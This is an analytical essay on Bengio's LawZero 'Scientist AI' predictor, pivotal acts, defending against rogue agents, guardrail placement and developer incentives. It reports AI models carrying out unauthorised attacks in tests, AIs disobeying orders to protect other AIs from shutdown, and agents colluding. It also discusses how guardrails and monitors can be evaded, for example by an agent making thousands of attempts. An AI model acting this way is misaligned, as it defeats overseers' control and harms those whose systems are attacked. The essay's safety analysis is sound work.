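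Postponement can still be valuable, because governments might agree on limits in the meantime, or researchers might learn to build safe agents. The idea of a pivotal act tends to make this easy to overlook. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for events that settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds. By that definition, raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Critics of the term object that it draws an artificial line and encourages people to look for a single heroic deed. Ten modest measures, none of them pivotal, would together lower the risk from 50% to 17% if each cut the remaining risk by a tenth.

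The strict definition is still useful because almost any research contributes something to a safer world if one follows its consequences far enough, and people who want funding have an incentive to follow them that far. The suggestion that Scientist AI would reduce the danger from agents by speeding up science in general is an argument of this kind, and it deserves some suspicion until somebody says which science would help and how.

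The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument, as applied to Scientist AI, is his inference that a powerful system would be dangerous. He is right that a feeble AI could not stop anyone, but LawZero intends its predictor to be highly capable, and safe because it has no goals. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that a pivotal system would need both the capability to kill everyone and a design that prevents it from doing so, though he doubts that anyone can produce such a design in time. His claim that there are "no pivotal weak acts" therefore does not rule out a strong predictor. The remaining dispute is whether people could do enough with its answers to stop rival projects, and whether they could rely on those answers.

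### What people could do with trustworthy answers

A predictor evaluates the plans it is given, but a scaffold can use those evaluations to make a plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each. That makes 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many to evaluate one at a time. But if the predictor can estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, the scaffold can choose the steps in order with only 200 questions. It may miss the best plan, but it will often find a good one. Bengio described essentially this method to 80,000 Hours as a way to build an agent from the predictor. The whole system is an agent if ordinary code carries out the chosen steps, but if people carry them out, it remains an adviser and the work proceeds at human speed.

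Better information is often not enough to stop a rival project, because the people who have it may lack the power to act on it. A company with perfect forecasts would still have no right to enter a competitor's data centre and no police to send there. Governments have these powers at home. Abroad, they can use threats and sabotage, which some strategists recommend as a deterrent. A predictor would therefore be most useful to those who are already powerful. It might also give them unwelcome predictions, such as that an attack would probably fail or start a war.

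The hardest builders to stop are the many people who download open-weight models. Stopping them would take permanent control over a large share of the world's computers, which no single operation could achieve. A predictor could estimate how well a scheme for such control would work, but people would have to run the scheme for as long as the danger lasted, even though many of those it covered would object. Bengio and colleagues remark that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent for defence, which suggests that they also see limits to what people can do with advice.

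For these reasons, a predictor seems unlikely to let a company stop all its rivals. It might let a powerful state stop a few large ones, at least for a while. If so, b would fall but stay well above zero, and the world would be exposed to whatever the state did next.

### Whether people could check a plan

Even a state would take a big risk by following a plan it did not understand. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why people could not check an AI's plan for a pivotal act. The AI might be deceiving them, and even if it were not, the plan would depend on facts they do not know.

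An honest predictor would deal with the deception. It would also help with the ignorance, because people could ask for the probability that the plan leads to a war, more than a thousand deaths, or a permanent dictatorship, instead of tracing every consequence themselves. Bengio and colleagues would let users ask for the reasons behind an answer, then for the justification of each reason, much as scientists question one another in peer review. These users would be better placed than Yudkowsky's chess player, who has only a billion positions to look at.

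The users must think of the right questions. Someone who asks about deaths and war may not ask whether the plan would destroy the trust that later agreements depend on. Broader questions, such as whether well-informed people would come to regret the plan, cover more but are vaguer, and the predictor has little evidence for answering them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for psychology, history and society, and for what people want, the training data usually contain only what somebody said, with no established facts to check it against. A plan to stop rivals would depend heavily on how governments, companies and soldiers react, so users would be relying on the predictor where its evidence is weakest.

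LawZero responds that the predictor should also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the scaffold can reject questions the predictor cannot answer reliably. If asked about an unprecedented operation against the world's AI developers, a well-designed predictor might often report that it cannot answer reliably. That would discourage a reckless plan, but it would not help anyone perform a pivotal act.

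Choosing the plan with the highest predicted chance of success tends to select one that the predictor overrates, as in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 10,000 candidate plans each have a 40% chance of success, and that the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be nearly 80%, even without any dishonesty. Bengio worries that a clever agent could find actions that a guardrail wrongly approves, and people who search hard for a plan could cause a similar problem without any agent.

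Bengio and colleagues also propose sometimes asking the predictor about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect on events, an idea that researchers on oracles had explored since 2017. This is meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. But if a campaign against rivals relied on the predictor throughout, its answers would affect events, and forecasts that left out this effect could be badly wrong.

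All of this assumes that the predictor is honest, which depends on LawZero's largely untested claim that C and R are small. Even an honest predictor would sometimes be wrong. Researchers running a series of medical experiments can learn to correct for its mistakes, but a government attacking its rivals' data centres gets only one attempt, so Yudkowsky's insistence on getting things right on the "first critical try" applies fully.

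### What the guardrail would block

Scientist AI's guardrail also limits its use against rivals. It withholds answers that would probably lead to harm, and a plan for sabotaging a competitor is an obvious candidate. Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail should hold back even a prediction that might improperly influence an election. A system that strict would be unlikely to help its owner destroy a rival's data centre. The better the guardrail works, the less useful the system is for coercion, so the people most worried about rogue agents cannot both keep a strict guardrail and use the system to coerce rivals.

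If a guardrail's designers count only catastrophes as harm, it could allow coercive plans. Counting ordinary wrongs as well would usually prevent this. Suppose a rival's agent has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and releasing a plan for sabotage would reduce the total chance of catastrophe to 20%, even after adding the risk of war. The odds of catastrophe would fall from 0.43 to 0.25. The logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old is about −0.5, so a guardrail that counts only catastrophes would let the plan through. If the list of harms also includes attacks on other people's property, and releasing the plan raises the chance of some listed harm to 70%, the logarithm is about 1.7, and a fairly strict guardrail would block the plan.

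The longer list seems much better. With the shorter one, anyone who could get the predictor to rate a rival as dangerous enough could get help with an attack, and a mistaken rating might be enough to start one. The longer list would still allow plenty of useful work, such as estimating the dangers of a new model, finding software flaws for the owners to fix, or comparing possible treaties.

However, a guardrail cannot constrain a company or state that controls the whole system, because the owner can shorten the list, raise the threshold or delete the check. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the owner had done this, and might assume it had.

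### Planning for a pivotal act as a danger in itself

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks such suspicions do harm long before anyone attacks. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers a developer that plans to use its AI to shut down all other projects by force. He accepts that advanced AI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first developer to succeed should therefore stop the others itself.

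Critch argues that the developer would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and that such people would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and, eventually, with one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Meanwhile, rivals would hear of the plan, if only from former employees, and would race harder to finish first because they feared for their property and perhaps their safety.

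The race model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an idea of how much this could matter. A team that expects the winner to shut it down by force will presumably feel more enmity, e, towards its rivals. Take five teams that do not know anybody's capability, with μ = 2. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20%. If plans for a pivotal act raise e to 1, it is 60%. (The model leaves out any disaster that a successful pivotal act would prevent, so it shows only the cost of planning one.)

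Critch would rather see developers show influential outsiders that their systems can do things those outsiders had not believed possible. The outsiders could then help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who prepare to do it.

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak and safe act would be enough, but concludes that if one actor cannot safely change the world's course in one move, many actors should change it gradually. He calls this a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which states and companies separately make their networks more secure and install equipment that can shut down computers running rogue agents. He admits that this would involve a great many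 coordination problems, but expects it to cause less alarm and leave room for correcting mistakes.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and Critch had not said what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter said that a system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated and need frequent updates, so a rogue AI might well hack it. A commenter on Critch's first post objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and said the people Critch was criticising had considered governments and international bodies but doubted that anyone could persuade them to act.

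These are fair criticisms of the immune system, which Critch barely sketches, but they do less to support the pivotal act. Yudkowsky's demand for detail applies at least as much to the pivotal act, because a developer that disabled everyone else's hardware would also have to deal with countries that refused to accept it, and would have to keep watching for new projects.

The main disagreement is about whether outsiders can be persuaded in time, and the evidence since 2022 is mixed. The White House's reviews of frontier models in 2026 showed some willingness to act, but they were voluntary. Yudkowsky has moved towards politics. By 2025 he and MIRI were campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, the one exception that *AGI Ruin* had allowed. Another commenter on Critch's first post said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability,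 and vice versa. A predictor that only its owner trusts would add to the owner's technical ability but not its political ability. If rival governments also trusted the predictor's estimates of the danger, it could help them reach an agreement, and nobody would need to use it for sabotage.

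## Defending against other people's agents without building one's own

A predictor that cannot stop other people from building dangerous agents might still help limit the harm those agents do. The chance that somebody builds one (b) would stay the same, but the chance that it causes a catastrophe (d) would fall. This would answer the objection only if people can defend themselves with a system that merely gives probabilities. If they need agents of their own, a non-agentic design would solve less of the problem than promised.

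Bengio and colleagues concede that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent for defence. Even with treaties, hostile people might turn a non-agentic AI into an agent, or an uncontrolled superintelligence might become a weapon in a conflict between states. Bengio had already proposed research on defensive AI in a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*.

The concession is about a superintelligence. The agents that defenders faced in 2026 were much weaker, and whether defenders need their own agent against them depends on the part of the defence.

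### Finding and fixing weaknesses

Agents already carry out cyberattacks. Defenders have to find weaknesses in their software, write and install fixes, detect and stop any attack that gets through, and repair the damage. They don't need an agent for any step where people have time to make the decisions themselves, or where the decisions are simple enough for a single-purpose automatic system.

AI is already good at finding weaknesses. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reported on flaws in the small internet-connected devices that much critical infrastructure relies on. Agents suit this work because they can try something, look at the result and try again. A predictor could support the same loop with less freedom. The scaffold would query it for the piece of code that most probably contains a flaw and the test that would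 best show whether the flaw exists, then run that test on an isolated copy. Bengio and colleagues propose the same cycle for research on diseases. Searching for flaws this way might be slower than using an agent, but nobody has built such a system to compare.

An ordinary model or a programmer can draft a fix for a security hole, and the predictor can estimate how likely the fix is to close the hole and how likely it is to break something else. People have good reason to stay involved, since a fix to a popular program ends up on millions of machines and an untrustworthy agent could hide a back door in it.

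Installing fixes is often the slow part. Suppose half of the machines still lacking a fix install it each week. If attackers need four weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, 6% of machines are still exposed by then. If AI cuts that time to one day, 91% are exposed. Automatic updates would reduce this exposure, which finding flaws faster would not. If half of the remaining machines updated every twelve hours, only 25% would be exposed after a day. Automatic updating is an old and narrow technology. Many organisations delay it because they fear an update will stop something from working, and a predictor could help by estimating that risk for a particular hospital or factory.

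An emergency in October 2026 tested all of these steps. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit it and found two critical flaws, and its developers released fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and several organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), reported no large wave of attacks. AI helped find the flaws, but restricting access, one of the most useful emergency measures, required no AI. It also mattered that the people who found the flaws wanted them fixed.

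Defenders may find software flaws before attackers more often if they search with the strongest models before weaker models can find the same flaws. This head start is short because open-weight models catch up within months. Events in 2026 fit this pattern. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks so far. The rise in attacks began that September. The head start helps against attackers who use last year's models, but it gives no protection from an agent built on a frontier model.

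### Detecting and stopping an attack

In late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well a carefully secured network would hold up if nobody was watching it. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, this one had no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The first model to complete one of the institute's easier networks did so only in April, in three of ten attempts, AISI reported.

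These results are bad news for anyone who relies on prevention alone, but they are less informative about defence as a whole. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the test: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended, and the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team and nobody to respond to an incident. The test therefore left out detection by people, response and recovery. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team alerted in the first hour would have had plenty of time to disconnect the network.

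Real attackers who used AI agents in 2026 were also fairly easy to notice. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, reported that such attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the agents were easy to detect because they made so much noise on a network. The agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

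The two findings are compatible. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and was still compromised, but by the strongest models available, with their safeguards off. The attackers in the NCSC's report often used cheap open models and mostly targeted organisations that had neglected the basics. Good practice was enough against common attackers in November 2026, but may not be enough a year later, when such attackers might have models as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since after the test it advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

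People cannot watch every machine all night, so detection needs automatic systems, and so do the most urgent responses. A rule with a good probability estimate behind it can handle many of these. Let p be the probability that some activity on a machine is an attack, c the cost of disconnecting the machine if the activity is innocent, and h the harm if it is an attack and nobody stops it. Disconnecting is the better choice when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

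p > c / (c + h)

If disconnecting an innocent laptop costs $200 and missing an attack costs $1 million, the system should disconnect the laptop whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.02%. For a hospital's records system, where a wrongful disconnection costs $2 million and a missed attack costs $10 million, the threshold is 17%, and below that the system should alert a person instead. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and LawZero wants its predictor to provide accurate ones.

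A system like this still acts on the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", since it decides what to let through, although its only goal is to avoid harm. Agency is therefore a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues suggest making an AI safer by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and shortening the time over which it can plan. A program that can only disconnect a machine is about as safe as possible by those standards.

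Recovery mostly needs people, spare equipment and practice. Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators urged chief executives in November 2026 to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery plans. A predictor could help decide which systems to restore first. Recovery deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about rogue AI, because an attacker with many targets will nearly always get into some of them. If a thousand organisations each have a 1% chance of being breached by an agent, at least one almost certainly will be. Cutting that chance to 0.1% still leaves a 63% probability of at least one breach. Whether breaches cause a catastrophe depends on how many happen at once and how quickly people can repair the damage. An offline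 copy of the data is equally useful for those repairs however clever the attacker was.

Modest improvements at several steps can together make a large difference. Suppose prevention, response and recovery each fail half the time, and a catastrophe requires all three to fail. Then d is 12.5%. If a predictor reduced each failure rate to 40%, d would fall to 6.4%, about half. This assumes the failures are independent. A far more capable attacker might defeat all three for the same reason, and the gain would then be much smaller.

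The prospects are worse if a rogue agent has already copied itself to computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three desperate measures: releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the agent down or crowd it out, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. All of them could do great damage and might still fail. A predictor could estimate each measure's consequences but could not make any of them a good option.

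### Biological defence

A dangerous agent might also help someone start a pandemic. Defending against disease involves much the same steps, and most of them are limited by things other than how fast anyone can think.

Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks do not require a system that plans. Companies that make DNA to order can automatically check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and a predictor might extend this to unlisted sequences by estimating the chance that they could cause harm. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and patient samples, and a narrow program can flag anything spreading unusually fast.

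Treatments take longer, mostly because of the work that follows their design. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after trials and manufacturing had taken up most of the intervening time. A predictor could save some of that time by picking better candidates and doses, and perhaps by allowing smaller trials. An autonomous agent would still have to wait for the same trials and manufacturing. Masks, ventilation and stockpiles also help against a pathogen nobody has identified yet.

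Biology creates a problem for the predictor's guardrail, because facts that help to design a vaccine can also help to design a weapon. A strict guardrail would withhold some of these facts from people trying to protect the public. Security teams already have a similar complaint. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictions in leading AI models slow defenders down during an incident, while attackers work without them. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, but the complaint is plausible. LawZero's design offers a partial remedy because the predictor considers a question's context, and the same answer is less risky when given to a verified public health laboratory than to an anonymous user. However, someone would have to verify users and would sometimes make mistakes.

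### Where a guardrail can sit

Defenders would much rather block a harmful action than clean up after it, which is the purpose of putting a guardrail on an agent. Its reach depends on who installs it:

| Who runs the guardrail | What it can check | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The whole task, and often the agent's written reasoning | Developers who refuse to install it, and anyone using an open-weight or stolen model |
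| A cloud provider | Who rents the chips, and what they run if the provider is allowed to look | Anyone with their own chips or with access to hijacked computers |
| The service that receives the agent's requests | Each request as it arrives | Attackers who get in through a flaw without making a request, and plans divided among many services |

The attacks of autumn 2026 show how much a guardrail's position matters. Martin reports that the attackers got their AI mainly from cheap open models and from resellers who illegally sell access to commercial ones. A guardrail at the developer could catch the resellers' customers, because their requests pass through the developer's computers, but it could not catch people who run open models. A cloud provider could catch some of those people, but a model that fits on a consumer graphics card can run without a cloud provider.

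A guardrail at the receiving end is the only one of the three that needs no cooperation from the agent's owner or the owner's suppliers. A bank could ask the predictor how likely a transfer is to be part of a fraud, whoever or whatever requested it, and a chemical supplier could do the same for an order. But each would see only part of what the agent is doing. Twenty orders from twenty suppliers might each look innocent but be dangerous together, and the suppliers would notice only if they pooled their records, which would reduce their customers' privacy somewhat.

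An agent can also keep trying. Suppose a service's guardrail wrongly allows one harmful request in a thousand. An agent that makes 5,000 different attempts has about a 99% chance of getting at least one through, but only about a 1% chance if the service locks it out after ten. Ordinary limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as much as the quality of the predictions, provided that the agent cannot open new accounts.

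Bengio's assurance that an agent will not outwit its guardrail assumes that one party trains both, and he told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless". A service does not train the agents that contact it, so the assurance does not cover its guardrail, which is the one that reaches the least cooperative owners. Such a guardrail could still be worth having, since spam filters face the same difficulty and stop most spam. But stopping most attacks is enough only if the rest are survivable, and attacks by a superintelligence might not be.

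### Whether defenders need agents after all

The argument for defensive agents starts from the advantages that agents give attackers. According to the NCSC, attackers' agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run in large numbers. They also never need a break. A small company with three IT staff cannot match this by asking a predictor questions. A rule can disconnect a suspicious laptop, but unlike an agent, it cannot work out where an intruder went next, follow the trail through a hundred machines and change its plan when the intruder does. Against a superintelligence, people who had to approve each step would probably be too slow even with excellent advice.

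Defenders cannot simply copy the attackers, as NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out, though it describes much that they can do to prepare. Dave Chismon, who wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for a while, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. One reason for the imbalance is that mistakes harm defenders more. An attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's computers loses an opportunity, but a hospital whose own agent crashes them suffers the harm it wanted to prevent.

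A defensive agent also needs wide access to whatever it protects, so anyone who gained control of it would have that access too. It might also misbehave without anyone taking control of it. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, according to Martin. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two models that later defeated Zero Energy, so the skill a defender would want came with a greater tendency to act without authorisation.

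Another doubt about using agents against other agents is that an agent ordered to shut down a rogue one might protect it or work with it instead. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He argues in his September 2026 post that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate and work together.

Finally, each defensive agent could itself become dangerous, so adding one raises b while lowering d. If b is 30% and d is 20%, the risk of catastrophe is 6%. Suppose 500 organisations adopt defensive agents, which halves d to 10%. If each agent has an independent 0.05% chance of becoming dangerous, b rises to 45% and the risk falls to 4.5%, but if the chance is 0.2%, b rises to 74% and the risk rises to 7.4%. The agents do more good than harm only if that chance is below about 0.11%. The real number of defenders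 would be far larger than 500, so the chance would have to be even lower. Many of them would also run the same few models, so a trick that worked on one model could disable a large share of the world's defences at once.

Nobody could show in 2026 that an agent met a standard like that. The better defense against that year's attackers was to fix flaws quickly, use narrow automatic systems to detect and contain intrusions, and leave the larger decisions to people with good advice. A predictor would improve most of this. It would not protect anyone from a rogue superintelligence. For that case, Bengio and colleagues want to use the predictor to find out whether a safe defensive agent is possible before anybody builds one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early guardrails could reduce the risk somewhat and so allow more time for this work, but the plan fails if a rogue superintelligence arrives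 first.

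## Whether a working safe system would change what rivals choose to build

Better defences limit the harm that agents do, but developers would still want to build agents. Bengio hopes that a system that is both safe and competitive would reduce that desire, which would lower b, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous agent.

### The argument from an existence proof

Bengio claims that developers race because they know of no way to be both safe and competitive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that, as he understood it, Anthropic thinks what it expects to build should probably be illegal, but carries on because others would otherwise build it more dangerously. Bengio said this was exactly his point. He argues that if such a company had a method that gave strong guarantees of safety and kept it competitive, it would benefit commercially from using it.

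A demonstration would also make it easier to pass a law Bengio wants, which would require developers to convince independent scientists that their systems are safe. As long as no developer can do that, the law amounts to a ban on advanced AI, and a government that fears falling behind other countries is unlikely to pass it. Once one developer can, the law is much more like an ordinary safety standard.

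A small model would be enough to show that safety and capability can go together, if it was more honest than an ordinary model of the same size and just as capable. Richer organisations could then build the full-sized version, so the demonstration would not have to be a product. Whether rivals would act on it depends on what they would have to give up.

### Two developers and one market

Suppose that two developers share a market worth 10, and that each builds either a safe system or a risky one. A developer that builds the risky system against a safe rival gains g from the rival. This is the capability gap, the competitive advantage that a developer gives up by choosing the safe system. Every risky system also costs both developers c in expected harm, since a catastrophe would not spare the competition. With c at 1, the developers end up with:

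| What they build | g = 3 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 5 each | 5 each |
| One risky, one safe | 7 for the risky one, 1 for the safe one | 4.5 for the risky one, 3.5 for the safe one |
| Both risky | 3 each | 3 each |

When g is 3, a developer whose rival builds the safe system gets 5 from building the safe system too and 7 from building the risky one. If the rival builds the risky system, the developer gets 1 from the safe system and 3 from the risky one. The risky system is better in both cases, so both developers build it and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if they both built the safe one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Bengio also uses for the position of companies and countries.

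When g is 0.5, a developer whose rival builds the safe system gets 5 from building the safe system and 4.5 from building the risky one. If the rival builds the risky system, the developer gets 3.5 from the safe system and 3 from the risky one. The developer therefore does better with the safe system whatever the rival builds, even without a promise from anyone.

In general, a developer that switches from safe to risky gains g and loses c, so it prefers the safe system when g < c. The harm it does to others has no effect on its choice. In the example, each risky system does 2 units of harm to the two companies combined, and its builder counts only the half that it suffers itself. The builder also ignores the harm to everybody else, which might be thousands of times larger.

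A government can change this with a legal penalty L on each risky system. The condition for choosing safety is then

g < c + L

If g is 3 and c is 1, the penalty must exceed 2. If a better safe system reduces g to 1.5, any penalty above 0.5 is enough. A better safe system and a stricter law can therefore partly substitute for each other.

The two measures also work well together when developers differ. Suppose that ten developers have gaps of 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 and so on up to 5.25, and that c is 1 for all of them. At first only one prefers the safe system. If an improvement in the safe system halves every gap, three do. With a penalty of 2 and no improvement, five do, and with both measures, all ten do. Both measures affect every developer at once, so unlike one developer's restraint, they keep their value when there are many possible builders.

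The penalty may depend on the gap g. If only one country penalises risky systems, it loses business to the others, but it loses less if its companies have a good safe system to sell. If Bengio is right that fear of losing business is what holds governments back, a smaller gap would make developers easier to persuade and governments more willing to penalise those who still build risky systems.

### What the model leaves out

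The c in the model is each developer's own estimate of the harm it will suffer. When g is 0.5, a developer who thinks that harm is a quarter as likely as its rivals do has a c of 0.25 and still builds the risky system. Bengio thinks such optimism is common because people want to feel good about their work, and he says it affected him for years. He had read some of the AI safety literature before 2019 but paid it little attention while he was trying to make AI smarter. The developers who most need a trustworthy predictor to correct their estimates may be the least likely to consult one.

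Some people hope that AI will replace humanity. For them, c is negative, and even a safe system with no gap would not be attractive. A penalty might deter them, but only if they cared about being punished and the authorities could find them.

A risky system may also attract new customers by doing work that the safe system cannot do, whereas the model includes only customers taken from a rival. If the new customers are worth v to the risky system's builder, the condition becomes g + v < c + L. For agents, v is probably large. *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* lists the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the causes of the rapid rise in agents' abilities. A system that only advises people cannot offer that value, however good its advice is.

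A small technical difference can produce a large g. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, seven companies were within about five months of one another. If the leader had adopted a safe design that set it back by five months, it would have dropped to around seventh place and lost the customers who always buy the best model, even though its system was almost as good. The effect would be greatest if developers expected the first superintelligence to capture the whole market. A developer that was slightly behind would then lose its entire share, so g would be 5. With c at 1, the safe system would be worthwhile only if the penalty were above 4.

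### What LawZero could show by late 2026

LawZero had not yet produced the demonstration that this argument needs. Its main result was a theoretical paper from mid-2026, in which Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for software to sort the training text but give no finished algorithm. Their claims about the predictor's accuracy assume ever more data and computing power, and they leave experiments to future work. Other papers on LawZero's research page include the original proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In that experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read a particular sentence, and the models could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. This matters for research into whether models can tell that someone is training or testing them, but it doesn't show how capable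 a Scientist AI would be.

According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that would monitor models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Bengio also wants to release the text-sorting software early. He told 80,000 Hours that the agent LawZero hopes to build on the predictor might take "more years than months".

LawZero raised money faster than it produced results. Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that it started with $30 million and more than 15 researchers. (Be Giant's figure of $40 million is about the same amount if it is in Canadian dollars.) In August 2025, it received a Gates Foundation grant, which LawZero (2025) said would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing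 resources for training and testing parts of the system at scale. Nvidia's support is weak evidence that the industry believes in the design, because Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind of AI.

By far the largest sum came that September, when Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. LawZero (2026) described this as "a commitment of up to" that amount, though some headlines reported it as money received. LawZero will use it for a Berlin office, more researchers and a dedicated computing facility in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept, but a full-sized model would take billions. The largest American technology companies are spending about 3,000 times the Canadian and German commitment on computing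 clusters in 2026.

LawZero's first planned experiment would train a small model from scratch by LawZero's own method and compare its honesty and capability with those of an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. The second would adapt a larger existing model through extra training. Bengio hopes that the model will become steadily less deceptive as this training continues, without losing capability.

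The capability half of the second experiment is hard to measure. LawZero has found that the benchmark scores of most open-weight models fall after a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks. A lower score might therefore come from LawZero's method or from the loss of this tuning. Researchers could control for this by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training and comparing the two copies.

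Even good results would leave rivals with reasons to wait. The small model could meet the conditions of LawZero's proof, but it would be too weak to compete. It would also be too weak for elaborate deception, so its honesty would be only modest evidence about larger models. The adapted model would be more capable, but it falls outside the proof, which requires training from scratch. A company deciding whether to abandon a profitable line of agents would probably want to see a full-sized system first, and no leading company has much reason to pay for one.

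Wiblin suggested that a company already far behind might risk working on Scientist AI. A leader that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind if the idea failed, whereas a trailing company has less to lose and might overtake its rivals. Bengio found this plausible but was more interested in a coalition of governments. Countries such as Canada and Germany have no leading position in AI to protect, so they can risk a design that might turn out to be less competitive. They would also gain bargaining power if the design worked.

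### Reasons to expect a small gap

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model and to be at least as capable. It can use the same kinds of neural network, the same chips and most of the same data, so it would benefit from nearly every improvement other developers make. Only the training objective and the way the data is prepared differ. He compares the method to the first stage of training a chatbot, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of text, and says this stage already works better than the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for successful actions.

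He also gives two reasons why the predictor might be better than its rivals. The first is that its reasoning consists of separate statements, each with a probability, and training penalises inconsistencies between them. An ordinary model can produce a plausible chain of reasoning that has little to do with its answer. The second is that the predictor looks for causes. A model that has learned only which things occur together will fail when circumstances change. One that has learned the underlying mechanism should cope better, because the laws of physics stay the same.

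Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably already be investing in the design if it were more capable. Bengio answered that they did not yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them from attending to anything beyond small improvements to their current methods. This is a fair reply for early 2026, but it becomes less convincing with every month after publication. It also weakens the existence-proof argument, because companies too busy to consider a promising idea may also be too busy to consider a demonstration. Bengio shares that worry.

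The gap is smallest for a guardrail because the developer can keep its agent. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the cost of computing. Bengio roughly agreed, but he thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Some companies already pay for something similar. Wiblin said Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, so replacing that monitor with an honest one might add little cost. The guardrail would still be a disadvantage whenever it wrongly blocked something a customer wanted.

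### Reasons to expect a large gap

Critics of Scientist AI argue that nobody can learn how the world works just by watching it. Suppose half of all patients take a certain medicine, and 80% of them recover, compared with 40% of those who don't take it. The medicine may work, or it may do nothing and be more popular with people who were healthier to begin with. Both explanations fit the figures, and more figures of the same kind would not help decide between them. A trial that gives the medicine to people at random would, because if the medicine does nothing, about 60% of each group will recover. An agent could run the trial, but a predictor has to rely on the data it receives.

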